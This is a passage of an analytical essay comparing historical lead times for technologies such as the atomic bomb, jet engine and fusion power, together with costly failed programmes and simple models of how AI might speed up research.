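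The Soviet Union also got help from Germany that spies could not provide. Khariton and a colleague found 100 tons of uranium oxide that the Germans had hidden, and Kurchatov estimated that it saved a year on his first experimental reactor. About 200 German specialists also went to work in the Soviet Union. The Americans and British had tried to prevent this. *On Soviet Nuclear Scent*, an article published by the CIA, describes how they seized scientists and materials ahead of the Soviet army and bombed a uranium plant in the future Soviet zone.

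American forecasters knew about the Soviet uranium shortage but overestimated its effect. Five days before the Soviet test, a CIA report still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. The agency had learned that a German factory was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, enough to make perhaps 60 tons of uranium metal, but its analysts trusted prewar geological surveys instead. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Arthur Compton, who had run the wartime laboratory in Chicago, said in 1948 that he would not be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970. Steury thinks the CIA also failed to allow for the "incalculable advantage" of knowing that a bomb could work.

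### How much time espionage saved

Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb programme mostly fall between one and three years. In *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that spies had advanced the programme by at least 18 months. The committee attributed part of this to Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who fled east in 1950, but acknowledged that he might not have passed on anything before he fled. Ord gives one to two years as the usual range. The historian Richard Rhodes prefers two years, mainly because Soviet physicists learned about plutonium in March 1943 instead of August 1945. The Federation of American Scientists also cites estimates of about two years. Carnegie Quarterly reports that the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence, which implies that espionage saved roughly two or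 three years.

Rhodes's argument is open to doubt. Two years' warning saves less than two years for a programme with 50 staff and almost no uranium. After 1945 the mines and plants probably determined the date of the test, so the bomb design could have arrived much later without delaying it. But Stalin could order the right kind of plant straight away only because Kurchatov already knew the route. A saving of one to two years seems most likely, and more of it probably came from knowing the route than from having the drawings. Historians may still revise this estimate. *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (The Moscow Times, 2019) reports that historians identified another spy, Oscar Seborer, more than 70 years after he passed on information about the bomb's design.

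### The hydrogen bomb, with less to copy

The hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission bomb to set off nuclear fusion, better shows what a follower can do when it knows little more than that the goal is reachable. In an article republished by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, dismisses as nonsense the popular story that Fuchs gave away this secret too. In 1948 Fuchs did pass on an American concept from 1946, but Los Alamos later had to abandon it.

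The United States tested a ten-megaton device in November 1952. Holloway says that Soviet officials did not know how powerful it was and were not sure that it had used fusion. The Soviet Union tested a weaker, layered design in August 1953. In the spring of 1954 Soviet aircraft collected debris from another American test. Analysis of the debris showed that this device had certainly used fusion, but did not reveal its design. Soviet physicists then worked out a two-stage bomb and tested it in November 1955. Shortly before the test, Kurchatov and others told the leadership that the Americans had probably found the same principle, judging by the size of their explosions.

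The Soviet Union went from clear proof to a test in about a year and a half. It could move so fast because it already had the plants, the fission bombs and a team that had been working on fusion for years.

### Later nuclear powers

| Country | First test | Years after Trinity | Main outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 4 | Stolen designs, German uranium and specialists |
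| Britain | October 1952 | 7 | Its own scientists' experience at Los Alamos |
| France | February 1960 | 15 | Little official help |
| China | October 1964 | 19 | Soviet training and equipment until 1960 |

These gaps mostly reflect when each government decided to build a bomb. Britain decided in January 1947 and took just under six years, while China decided in January 1955 and took just under ten. Both were slower than the United States had been after September 1942, though both spent far less. China then went from a fission bomb to a hydrogen bomb in only three years, compared with seven for the United States and eight for France.

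By one count, 34 countries have tried to get nuclear weapons and only 9 succeeded. The successful programmes took 14 years on average (standard deviation 13), and the unsuccessful ones lasted 20 (standard deviation 11), excluding six whose histories are uncertain. The average successful programme took more than twice as long as the American one, even if the American one is counted as starting with the news of fission.

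Many of these governments wanted a bomb only mildly, so their record does not show that proof of feasibility slowed anyone down. A Swiss commission recommended nuclear arms, but the project produced little except more committees and reports. Other governments could rely on an ally's weapons, or gave up under pressure. The United States was a very rich country at war when it built the first bomb, and few of its followers had comparable resources or urgency.

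### Whittle's engine in America

The United States openly received all four kinds of help with the jet engine. General Henry Arnold, the head of the US Army Air Forces, visited Britain in 1941 and arranged for a Whittle engine to go to General Electric. The engine, a test unit called the W.1X, arrived that October with drawings of the more advanced W2B and a team from Whittle's company, Power Jets. The company had assembled the W.1X partly from components it considered unfit to fly.

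General Electric already made turbines that used exhaust gas to compress air for piston engines, so its staff understood much of Whittle's engine. Their version powered the Bell XP-59A on its first flight in October 1942. Power Jets had taken 64 months from its founding to a first flight, while the Americans took 12 months to reach theirs. They avoided most of the years that Whittle's team had spent on combustion problems and broken turbines.

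Yet no American jet fought in the war. The Bell aircraft was slower than the best piston-engined fighters, and the Army used it mainly for training. A better jet, the Lockheed P-80, was just reaching units when the fighting ended. Britain had taken 38 months to get from its first jet flight to a fighter in service, but Japan surrendered 34 months after the first American jet flight. To get a jet into combat, the Americans would have had to develop a fighter faster than the British had, and a borrowed engine helped much less with that.

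### How long a leader stays alone

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared the dates at which rival powers acquired six strategic technologies, to judge whether one AI project could get far enough ahead of the others to dominate them.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 |
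| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

He concludes that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical. The average is about 26 months, but no gap in the table is close to it. In the three short gaps, both countries were already near the end of their own programmes. A country can't develop a satellite launcher within four months of learning that a rival has one, so these cases are multiples and are weak evidence of how fast a follower can catch up. The other three gaps, of three to five years, are better evidence.

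Some of the figures also depend on which event is chosen as the end point. The 36-month gap for the fusion bomb ends with the Soviet two-stage test of 1955. If the layered bomb of 1953 were counted instead, the gap would be nine months. The missile dates appear to be when the missiles entered service. If test flights were counted instead, the order would reverse, because the Soviet Union flew its first intercontinental missile in August 1957, before the Americans managed a full-range flight.

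The table covers only technologies that two superpowers were racing to acquire. Leads were much longer when knowledge travelled slowly. Bostrom notes that China kept silk-making to itself for over two thousand years. Where nobody is racing, a lead may not matter much. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives the example of electricity, which made Thomas Edison rich without giving America lasting dominance.

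Even a long lead in weapons technology gives a country little advantage until it has built enough weapons. The United States was the only nuclear power for 49 months, but it had only 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948, according to Carnegie Quarterly. Fuchs told Moscow how few there were, and Stalin took a hard line over Berlin and Eastern Europe despite the American monopoly.

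## Well-funded programmes that did not deliver

The seven technologies, from the atomic bomb to mRNA vaccines, are famous because they worked. Like the government studies of the 1960s, the sample therefore leaves out projects that had a plausible principle, money and talented people but produced nothing useful. Using it as a reference class, a set of past cases for estimating how a new one will go, makes lead times look shorter and more certain than they were.

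In 1946, the US Air Force began work on both ballistic missiles and a nuclear-powered bomber. A historian listing important weapons would include the missiles but omit the bomber, which never flew despite 15 years of work and a billion dollars. Failures inside successful programmes, such as the wartime attempt to synthesize penicillin, are also easy to forget.

### Germany's reactor and the graphite story

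German scientists started early, but Germany ended the war without a working reactor. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor experiments, records that the chemist Paul Harteck alerted the German War Office to nuclear developments in April 1939. According to Ord, the Germans had worked out by July 1940 that a reactor could make material for a bomb.

Germany's failure to build a working reactor during the war is usually attributed to a mistake about graphite. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In January 1941 the physicist Walther Bothe concluded that graphite absorbed too many. The Germans then relied on heavy water, most of it from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

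Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reworked the measurements and rejected this explanation. Bothe measured neutron capture in his graphite at 9.2 millibarns, a unit of nuclear target area. To find out how much of this came from impurities, he burned some of the graphite and tested the ash, and attributed only 1.7 millibarns to them. That left 7.5 for the carbon itself, close to the 7.8 that a colleague had calculated as the most a reactor could tolerate. But the worst impurity was boron, and some of it escapes when graphite burns, so the ash test missed it. Enrico Fermi ran the same test in America that month and lost more than half of his boron.

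Using modern data, Park and colleagues put the neutron absorption cross-section of Bothe's graphite at 7.7 millibarns, compared with 4.1 for the graphite made for Fermi's 1942 reactor and about 3.2 for pure carbon. So Bothe was wrong about carbon but right that Germany's best graphite was a poor moderator. Within months, Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen found that the graphite contained boron, an impurity that absorbs neutrons. The German army knew this by February 1942 but thought nobody could make purer carbon in practice. The Americans made it from an unusually clean petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. Germany had lost its American coke imports in 1940 and was short of coke even for steel.

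Park and colleagues call a German graphite reactor infeasible, which may be slightly too strong. In early 1941 an American manufacturer also declined to try making boron-free graphite, because the research would take too long. The following year the US government gave the work its highest priority, and the same company produced the graphite Fermi needed.

The German government never gave graphite, or the project as a whole, that kind of priority. In the winter of 1941–42 the army decided it could justify the research only if an application was certain in the foreseeable future, and handed the work to the education ministry. Germany probably spent about 8 million marks ($3 million) on the project, while the Americans spent almost $2 billion on theirs. The German project is therefore a doubtful example of a well-funded failure.

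Historians still argue about whether the German physicists wanted a bomb. In *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016), Gottstein writes that Heisenberg, the leading physicist on the project, avoided calculating a precise critical mass and was relieved when the government dropped the idea of a weapon. *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) quotes Rudolf Peierls's less flattering view that the Germans overestimated the difficulties because they never made a careful estimate. However, the army's 1942 review put the critical mass at 10 to 100 kilograms, a range that included the British figure, so ignorance of the critical mass probably was not decisive.

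Design mistakes also caused delays. Ord notes that most of the German experiments arranged the uranium in layers, and that the team did not try the more efficient lattice until February 1945. But the war in Europe ended three months before Hiroshima, so even a German programme that matched the American schedule would have finished too late.

### The nuclear-powered aircraft

A nuclear aircraft would heat the air in its jet engines with a reactor instead of burning fuel, so it could stay up for days. General Electric tried passing the air straight through the reactor, while Pratt & Whitney tried carrying the heat to the engine in liquid metal. Either way, the aircraft had to lift a reactor and enough shielding to protect its crew.

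In 1948 scientists reviewing the idea of a nuclear-powered aircraft for the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that it would take about 15 years and well over a billion dollars. GAO, the US government's audit office, found that the programme had cost $1.04 billion by June 1961. Engineers had run jet engines on reactor heat on the ground, but nobody had built a prototype aircraft.

The auditors put much of the blame on management. The programme had eight successive aims between April 1952 and March 1961, one of which lasted about two months. According to Air Force Materiel Command, the first plan was to fly a converted B-36 bomber in 1956, but the Secretary of Defense cancelled that plan in 1953. The government also spent $17 million on facilities it hardly used, including an $8 million test building in Idaho that was later used for storage.

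In July 1959 the Pentagon's research director complained that managers of the nuclear-powered aircraft programme had spent most of the money on trying to fly soon and very little on developing a better reactor. He thought they were at least four years from an engine that could "just barely fly". Two months earlier, the Atomic Energy Commission's advisers had judged that engineers could now build a reactor for an experimental aircraft. The two views are compatible, because an experimental aircraft would not need to be militarily useful.

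President Kennedy ended the programme in March 1961, telling Congress that a first experimental flight would cost at least another $1 billion. In the same message he backed a large increase in Polaris and Minuteman missiles, which could reach their targets in about half an hour without a crew. The programme's aims had kept changing partly because missiles kept improving. Steadier management might have got an aircraft into the air, but the aircraft would probably have had no mission.

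### The X-ray laser

In the late 1970s physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California proposed a laser powered by a nuclear explosion. Thin rods, each aimed at a Soviet missile, would surround a bomb in space. The rods would turn some of the blast's energy into beams of X-rays in the instant before it destroyed them. An underground test in 1980 seemed to show that the principle worked. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, promoted the laser to President Reagan, who announced a missile defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, in 1983.

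GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) examined statements to officials about the X-ray laser. In December 1983 Teller told the president's science adviser that it was ready for engineering. A year later he wrote about a more powerful version, which nobody had tested, and said that a single device the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force.

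Roy Woodruff, who was responsible for the laboratory's weapons work, drafted corrections, but the director preferred that he not send them. In one draft, Woodruff wrote that even the original version could not reach its target brightness before the end of the century at current funding. He wrote that about $150 million a year might get it there sooner, but a complete weapon would then take more years and several billion dollars. However, the auditors found that the laboratory's official statements, including some of Woodruff's, had made claims similar to many of Teller's.

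The measurements were also in doubt. The instruments recorded light from reflectors that the beam was supposed to illuminate, but the bomb could also make the reflectors glow. The Department of Energy told GAO in 1986 that there was no controversy over whether the laser had worked, only over how intense it could become. Even if that was right, nobody had shown that a useful weapon was possible. Each test also needed a nuclear explosion, so physicists could not try dozens of variations.

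The Soviet Union could have defended against the laser fairly simply by building faster-burning rockets. Air absorbs X-rays, so these rockets could have finished their powered flight while the atmosphere still shielded them. A Los Angeles Times editorial, *Bad Time for More Star Wars*, drew on an Associated Press investigation and put the laser's cost at $1.8 billion. The project ended in 1992, when the United States stopped nuclear testing.

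### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge, translate languages and understand speech. It cost about 54 billion yen, or $400 million. The engineers chose logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. They designed machines with hundreds of parallel processors to do this quickly.

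The machines roughly met their speed target of 100 million logical inferences a second, but few people wanted them because ordinary processors were improving so fast. If ordinary processors double in speed every two years, a special design that starts ten times faster loses its advantage in less than seven years. The software was a bigger disappointment, because writing down enough facts and rules for a computer to understand everyday language proved far harder than processing them quickly. In 1992 the ministry offered the project's software free to anyone.

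The aims were achievable, but only decades later and by a different method. Computers now translate and converse well, having learned to do so from huge amounts of text, on chips first developed for graphics.

### Fusion power

Fusion joins light nuclei, usually two forms of hydrogen, and releases energy. The hydrogen bomb proved in 1952 that people could cause fusion on a large scale. A power station has to do it steadily, at over 100 million degrees, and produce much more energy than it uses.

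Two British physicists applied to patent a fusion reactor in 1946. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. In 1997 the JET experiment in England produced 16 megawatts of fusion power while using about 24 megawatts to heat the fuel.

The National Ignition Facility at Livermore uses lasers to compress a tiny fuel pellet. *So Far Unfruitful, Fusion Project Faces a Frugal Congress* reports that the facility missed its 2012 deadline for ignition after costing more than $5 billion. It achieved ignition ten years later, when a pellet released 3.15 megajoules from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules of electricity, roughly a hundred times the energy the pellet released.

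As of 2026, no fusion plant supplies electricity to customers. ITER, an international reactor under construction in France, has cost more than 20 billion euros. Its 2024 schedule puts full operation with fusion fuel in 2039, and even then it will not generate electricity. Private companies have raised billions of dollars and promise power stations sooner, mostly in the 2030s.

More money would surely have helped fusion. Its supporters say governments never paid for a serious attempt, and American spending fell below even the lowest level in a 1976 plan. That plan projected a demonstration reactor around 1990 at the highest level of funding and none ever at the lowest. But ITER and the National Ignition Facility had plenty of money and were still many years late. Engineers also need materials that can survive years of neutron bombardment, and they have no powerful fusion source in which to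 test them.

### A weapon that worked and decided nothing

The German army began developing liquid-fuelled rockets in 1932, and its V-2 first flew successfully in October 1942. From September 1944 Germany launched about 3,000 of them, mostly at London and Antwerp. The V-2 travelled faster than sound, so its targets had no warning and no defence. It killed several thousand people, and even more prisoners died building it.

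The V-2 programme cost around 2 billion marks, roughly a quarter of what the Americans spent on the atomic bomb, and had very little military effect. Each V-2 carried about a ton of explosive and could miss by several kilometres. All the V-2s together delivered about 3,000 tons. In March 1945 the RAF's bombers, which were reusable, dropped more than 4,500 tons on Dortmund in one day.

The V-2's engineers succeeded, but such a weapon made economic sense only later, when rockets could carry nuclear warheads. The V-2 counts as a 12-year success only if the end point is first operational use rather than use that changed an outcome.

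| Programme | Dates | Approximate cost | Main cause of failure | Other cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German nuclear project | 1939–45 | $3 million | Organization | Materials |
| Nuclear aircraft | 1946–61 | $1 billion | Better rival | Engineering |
| X-ray laser | 1978–92 | $1.8 billion | Physics | Better rival (Soviet countermeasures) |
| Fifth Generation | 1982–92 | $400 million | Better rival | Engineering |
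| Fusion power | 1946 to now | Tens of billions of dollars | Engineering | Materials and economics |
| V-2 | 1932–45 | $500 million | Economics | Engineering (poor accuracy) |

### What the failures do to the median

Leaving unfinished programmes out of an average is a mistake, because we know they will take at least as long as they have so far. Fusion power, for example, has already taken more than 80 years. Statisticians call such cases right-censored.

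The table below measures the time from device concept to use on a scale that mattered, but dates the Fifth Generation from the start of the project. It has no separate entry for the German nuclear project because it already includes the atomic bomb. It also omits the V-2 because that led to missiles that did matter.

| Technology | Years |
|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 5½ |
| Recombinant DNA | 13 |
| Penicillin | 15 |
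| Jet engine | 22 |
| mRNA vaccines | 31 |
| Transistor | 35 |
| Radar (Chain Home) | 36 |
| Fifth Generation computers | Over 44 |
| X-ray laser weapon | Over 48 |
| Fusion power | Over 80 |
| Nuclear aircraft | Over 80 |

The median for the seven successes is 22 years. Including the four failures raises it to 35 years. The mean of all eleven cannot be calculated, because the figures for the failures have no upper limit. With four more failures like these, more than half the entries would be unfinished, and the median would have no upper limit either.

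One could object that nobody has worked seriously on a nuclear aircraft since 1961, so the clock should stop there. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when patients leave a trial early, handles this. Each time a programme finishes, it counts only the programmes still running at that point. The Fifth Generation drops out after 10 years, the X-ray laser after 14 and the aircraft just before 15, so

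chance of being unfinished after 31 years = 10/11 × 8/9 × 5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 ≈ 40 per cent

After 22 years the chance that a programme is still unfinished is 54 per cent, and the median time to finish is 31 years. That median is probably too low, because the method assumes that the cancelled programmes would otherwise have finished about as quickly as the rest, and sponsors tend to cancel the ones that are going badly.

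None of these medians is a good estimate for technology in general, because the successes were chosen for their importance and the failures because they were large and well documented. The 36 per cent failure rate is also just a result of choosing four failures and seven successes.

A fair sample would have to include programmes from when they were first funded, before anyone knew how they would turn out. A researcher could take every project above a certain size in one year's government budgets, apply the same start and end points to each, and follow them for several decades. Kennedy's 1961 message suggests that such a list would include many failures that few people remember. Besides cancelling the nuclear aircraft, he withdrew the Snark missile as obsolete, cut the B-70 bomber to a few prototypes, and dropped the Eagle missile because no aircraft would carry it.

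The Los Angeles Times editorial reports that $7.7 billion of the roughly $30 billion spent on the Strategic Defense Initiative by then, about a quarter, had gone to projects that the government later cancelled. The remaining projects had not produced a working missile defence either.

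## Which parts of the time greater intelligence could shorten

For almost all of the seven technologies, working out the theory took less than a fifth of the time. Doing the theory instantly would therefore have delivered most of them only slightly sooner, unless better thinking also shortened the work on materials, experiments and factories.

### The seven technologies side by side

The first table gives the lead times in years. Radar has two rows because Chain Home and the cavity magnetron developed separately.

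| Technology | Phenomenon to device | Phenomenon to use | Concept to device | Concept to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 6.5 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Chain Home | 47 | 52 | 31 | 36 |
| Cavity magnetron | 13–16 | 19 | 2–5 | 8 |
| Jet engine | 34 | 48 | 7 | 22 |
| Transistor | 62 | 75 | 22 | 35 |
| Penicillin | 11 | 15 | 11 | 15 |
| Recombinant DNA | 6 | 15 | 3 | 13 |
| mRNA vaccines | 34 | 43 | 22 | 31 |

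The transistor's first two figures count from about 1885. Counting from the experiments of 1947 would make them 0 and 12.

The second table shows the percentage of calendar time during which each factor limited progress. The last column gives the years that would remain if all the theory and idle time disappeared.

| Technology and period | Theory | Materials | Experiment | Manufacturing | Organization | Idle | Years left |
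|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1939–45 | 16 | 22 | 8 | 44 | 10 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Chain Home, 1888–1940 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 89 | 5.6 |
| Cavity magnetron, 1924–43 | (in experiment) | 0 | 88 | 12 | (in manufacturing) | 0 | 8–18 |
| Jet engine in Britain, 1930–44 | 0 | 0 | 37 | 22 | 11 | 30 | 10 |
| Transistor, 1925–60 | 17 | 49 | 7 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 28.5 |
| Penicillin, 1928–44 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 16 | 3 | 65 | 5.5 |
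| Recombinant DNA, 1969–82 | 0 | 23 | 44 | 15 | 18 | 0 | 13 |
| mRNA vaccines, 1990–2021 | 0 | 51 | 27 | 1 | 0 | 21 | 25 |

Chain Home's last year, when the stations were ready but the German attack had not yet come, is counted in the years left but not in any of the shares.

Theory rarely caused long delays. This is partly because the timelines for the jet engine, recombinant DNA and mRNA vaccines start at the device concept, when someone had already done much of the thinking. But the timelines for the atomic bomb and Chain Home start at the discovery of the phenomenon, and theory took little time there either.

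The technologies differ more in what filled the rest of the time. In the wartime physics projects, it was mostly building and testing equipment. The transistor needed purer crystals and better control of manufacturing. In medicine, people had to find substances that the body would tolerate and then test them on patients.

These groups are small, and urgency may explain the differences better than the field of science does. The bomb, Chain Home and penicillin each took about five and a half years, excluding theory and idle time. The close match is partly luck, but war or the threat of war drove all three, unlike the transistor, recombinant DNA and most of the work on mRNA.

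The order of the work differed too. The factories for the bomb had to come first, and a single bomb could destroy a city, so the bomb went from its first test to use in three weeks. The transistor needed another twelve years after the first one worked, because a single transistor was of little use.

### Adding up the speed-ups

Suppose a project consists of parts that follow one another. Let *t*ᵢ be the time that part *i* takes, and *s*ᵢ the factor by which greater intelligence speeds it up. The new total is

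*T*′ = *t*₁/*s*₁ + *t*₂/*s*₂ + … = Σ *t*ᵢ/*s*ᵢ

If one part cannot go faster, its *s* is 1, and *T*′ cannot fall below the length of that part. If that part takes half the project's original time, the project can go at most twice as fast, even if everything else becomes instant. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

In Ord's division of the American bomb programme, about 42 months passed before the government made a major commitment, and another 36 months after it. Suppose greater intelligence had made the first period ten times as fast and the second, mostly construction, one and a half times as fast:

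42 ÷ 10 + 36 ÷ 1.5 = 4.2 + 24 ≈ 28 months, instead of 78

The first bomb would then have been ready around the middle of 1941. Construction would have taken up nearly all the remaining time. Speeding up the early period a hundredfold instead of tenfold would have saved less than four more months, while doubling the speed of construction instead of increasing it by 50% would have saved six more months.

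The tenfold figure is generous, because it treats the whole early period as thinking. For much of it, physicists were trying to separate isotopes and officials were making up their minds. Using the shares in the table instead, suppose theory goes ten times as fast, organization no faster, and everything else one and a half times as fast. The 79 months from the publication of fission to Hiroshima then become

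13 ÷ 10 + (17 + 6 + 35) ÷ 1.5 + 8 ≈ 48 months

So two reasonable ways of labelling the same events give answers 20 months apart.

Design took three of the 343 days for Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine, so eliminating design time would have saved less than 1 per cent of the total.

However, that count leaves out the earlier research that made such a quick design possible. Counting from 1990, insight could have saved much more time. If it had removed the idle years and halved the time spent on materials, mRNA vaccines would have taken about 17 years instead of 31.

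### Why the parts are not fixed

A cleverer team would often do different work, which the formula misses because it treats each part as a fixed amount of work done faster or slower. With more foresight, Whittle's engineers might have skipped the two years they spent trying to vaporise fuel. Genentech avoided the strictest safety rules by building its insulin gene from chemicals. At Hanford, the spare fuel channels that DuPont's engineers had insisted on let the reactor run despite xenon poisoning. Good judgement saved time or could have saved it in each case, but the savings would appear under experiment, organization or manufacturing, not theory.

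Better thinking can also replace some experiments with calculation. Generous and colleagues give the example of predicting protein structures, where accuracy for the hardest proteins in a regular competition rose from about 14 to 32 per cent between 1994 and 2016. At that rate, predictions would not have matched laboratory measurements until the 2070s, but the AI system AlphaFold came close within a few years. They also cite weather forecasting, where an AI model ran 45,000 times faster than older simulations. Faster computers alone would not have delivered that gain until about 2045.

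Their third example is weaker. AI identified nearly 400,000 new stable compounds, which would have taken 160 years at the earlier rate of 2,500 a year. But these are mostly predictions, and somebody still has to make each compound and test whether it is useful. AlphaFold also learned from structures that biologists had spent decades measuring. Nobody had comparable data on uranium plants in 1941, and the MAUD committee underestimated the cost of one by a factor of more than 40.

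Adding more thinkers also has limits. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) imagines a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but someone would have to develop it first.

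Trammell also points out that copies of one AI model tend to share the same biases, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Shared biases could undermine Groves's strategy of paying for rival methods in case one failed. If several copies of a model choose methods that fail for the same reason, backing all those methods is no safer than backing one.

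### How far thinking can replace other inputs

Economists have a more flexible version of the speed-up formula. Let *L* be the amount of thinking, *K* the amount of some other input, such as experiments, and *Y* the pace of progress. All three start at 1. If the two inputs matter equally,

*Y* = (½*L*^*ρ* + ½*K*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

The number *ρ* describes how easily one input can replace the other. If it is negative and *K* stays at 1, then even unlimited thinking cannot raise the pace above 2^(−1/*ρ*):

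| *ρ* | Maximum speed-up from unlimited thinking |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 4 |
| −0.4 | About 6 |
| −0.2 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 |
| 0 | No limit |

At *ρ* = −1, this is the earlier formula for a project that spends half its time on each input. So the simple arithmetic assumes that thinking is a poor substitute for anything else. Economists' estimates of *ρ* range from −1.2 to −0.15, according to *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay on whether AI could rapidly improve itself without more computer chips. The simple arithmetic is therefore near the pessimistic end of that range.

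The speedup depends heavily on *ρ*. If thinking has a weight of 16 per cent, the theory share for the bomb, unlimited thinking makes the project only 1.2 times as fast at *ρ* = −1, but 2.4 times as fast at *ρ* = −0.2, which would cut 79 months to about 33.

The essay argues that *ρ* for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. Most estimates come from industries where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, so they are weak evidence about the effect of a thousandfold increase in thinking. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Over long periods, firms reorganize to use whatever they have most of, which weakens the limits.

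One reader of the essay objected that the formula treats the two inputs alike, so it also implies that more computing power can speed up AI research by only a small factor if the number of researchers stays the same. If AI companies had their present staff but only a man with an abacus to run the experiments, the formula with *ρ* = −0.4 implies that giving them modern chips would speed up their work only about sixfold, which is absurd.

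That is a good reason to distrust the formula for very large changes in either direction. The essay's case for a high *ρ* is also much stronger for software than for factories. An AI researcher can often learn something from a smaller, cheaper experiment, but the engineers at Oak Ridge could not learn how to run a half-mile-long plant from a benchtop model.

### Proofs and codes

By late 2026, AI had shortened the time spent on theory far more than any other part of the process. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI showed that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. The question had been open for roughly 90 years, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The agents took about 88 hours, and producing and checking a formal version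 of the proof in the programming language Lean took another 17.

The 88 hours are the time taken by a successful attempt. OpenAI said, in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that it had set its agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem and a few others. More than half of the text they produced went on problems other than Navier–Stokes. OpenAI had started because of rumours that somebody had solved two of the problems, so it may have had some of a follower's advantage. The agents could also draw on 90 years of other people's mathematics. Even so, no group of human mathematicians could have done the same work in four days.

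In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that is meant to resist quantum computers. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, according to Constantin (2026), *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*. The attack halved HAWK's key strength. If a code takes 2¹²⁸ steps to break, halving its strength reduces that to 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion times fewer. The findings did not affect any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

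A proof or an attack on a code is easy to check and doesn't require building anything. Generous and colleagues use such problems to illustrate how AI could change the cost of research. They estimate that six human experts might produce one promising idea for breaking a code in a year, for perhaps a million dollars. AI can generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. At those prices, an AI attempt is worth making even if it is three million times less likely to succeed than the experts' idea.

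Making ideas easier to try could also shorten the periods when little or no work is done on them, and this may matter more. Penicillin was neglected for ten years because hardly anyone thought it worth the trouble, and an AI system could look into thousands of neglected papers. But someone would still have had to pay for the Oxford team's laboratory, and Whittle's engine went undeveloped even though the Air Ministry had read his proposal.

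### Software research

AI research needs both thinking and experiments, and the experiments run on computers. METR, an outside evaluator with access to internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

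The estimate is uncertain. It ranged from a 1.1 to a 2.9 times speed-up depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when the analysis included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions covered the bottleneck analysis, so outsiders cannot check this.

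If the central estimate is right, AI must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. A model's abilities depend on the computing power used to train it as well as on its algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Better algorithms in turn require both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and *ρ* is 0, then

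pace = √(labour × experiments)

If the experiments stay the same, labour has to rise by the square of the increase in pace, so going 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Cotra thinks the true figure may now be about 10 times, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about 12 times.

Those numbers fit a *ρ* of 0 reasonably well, but they don't rule out −0.4, which would require 5 to 22 times as much labour. They are evidence against −1, which, with equal weights, would let algorithms improve at most twice as fast, however much labour AI supplied.

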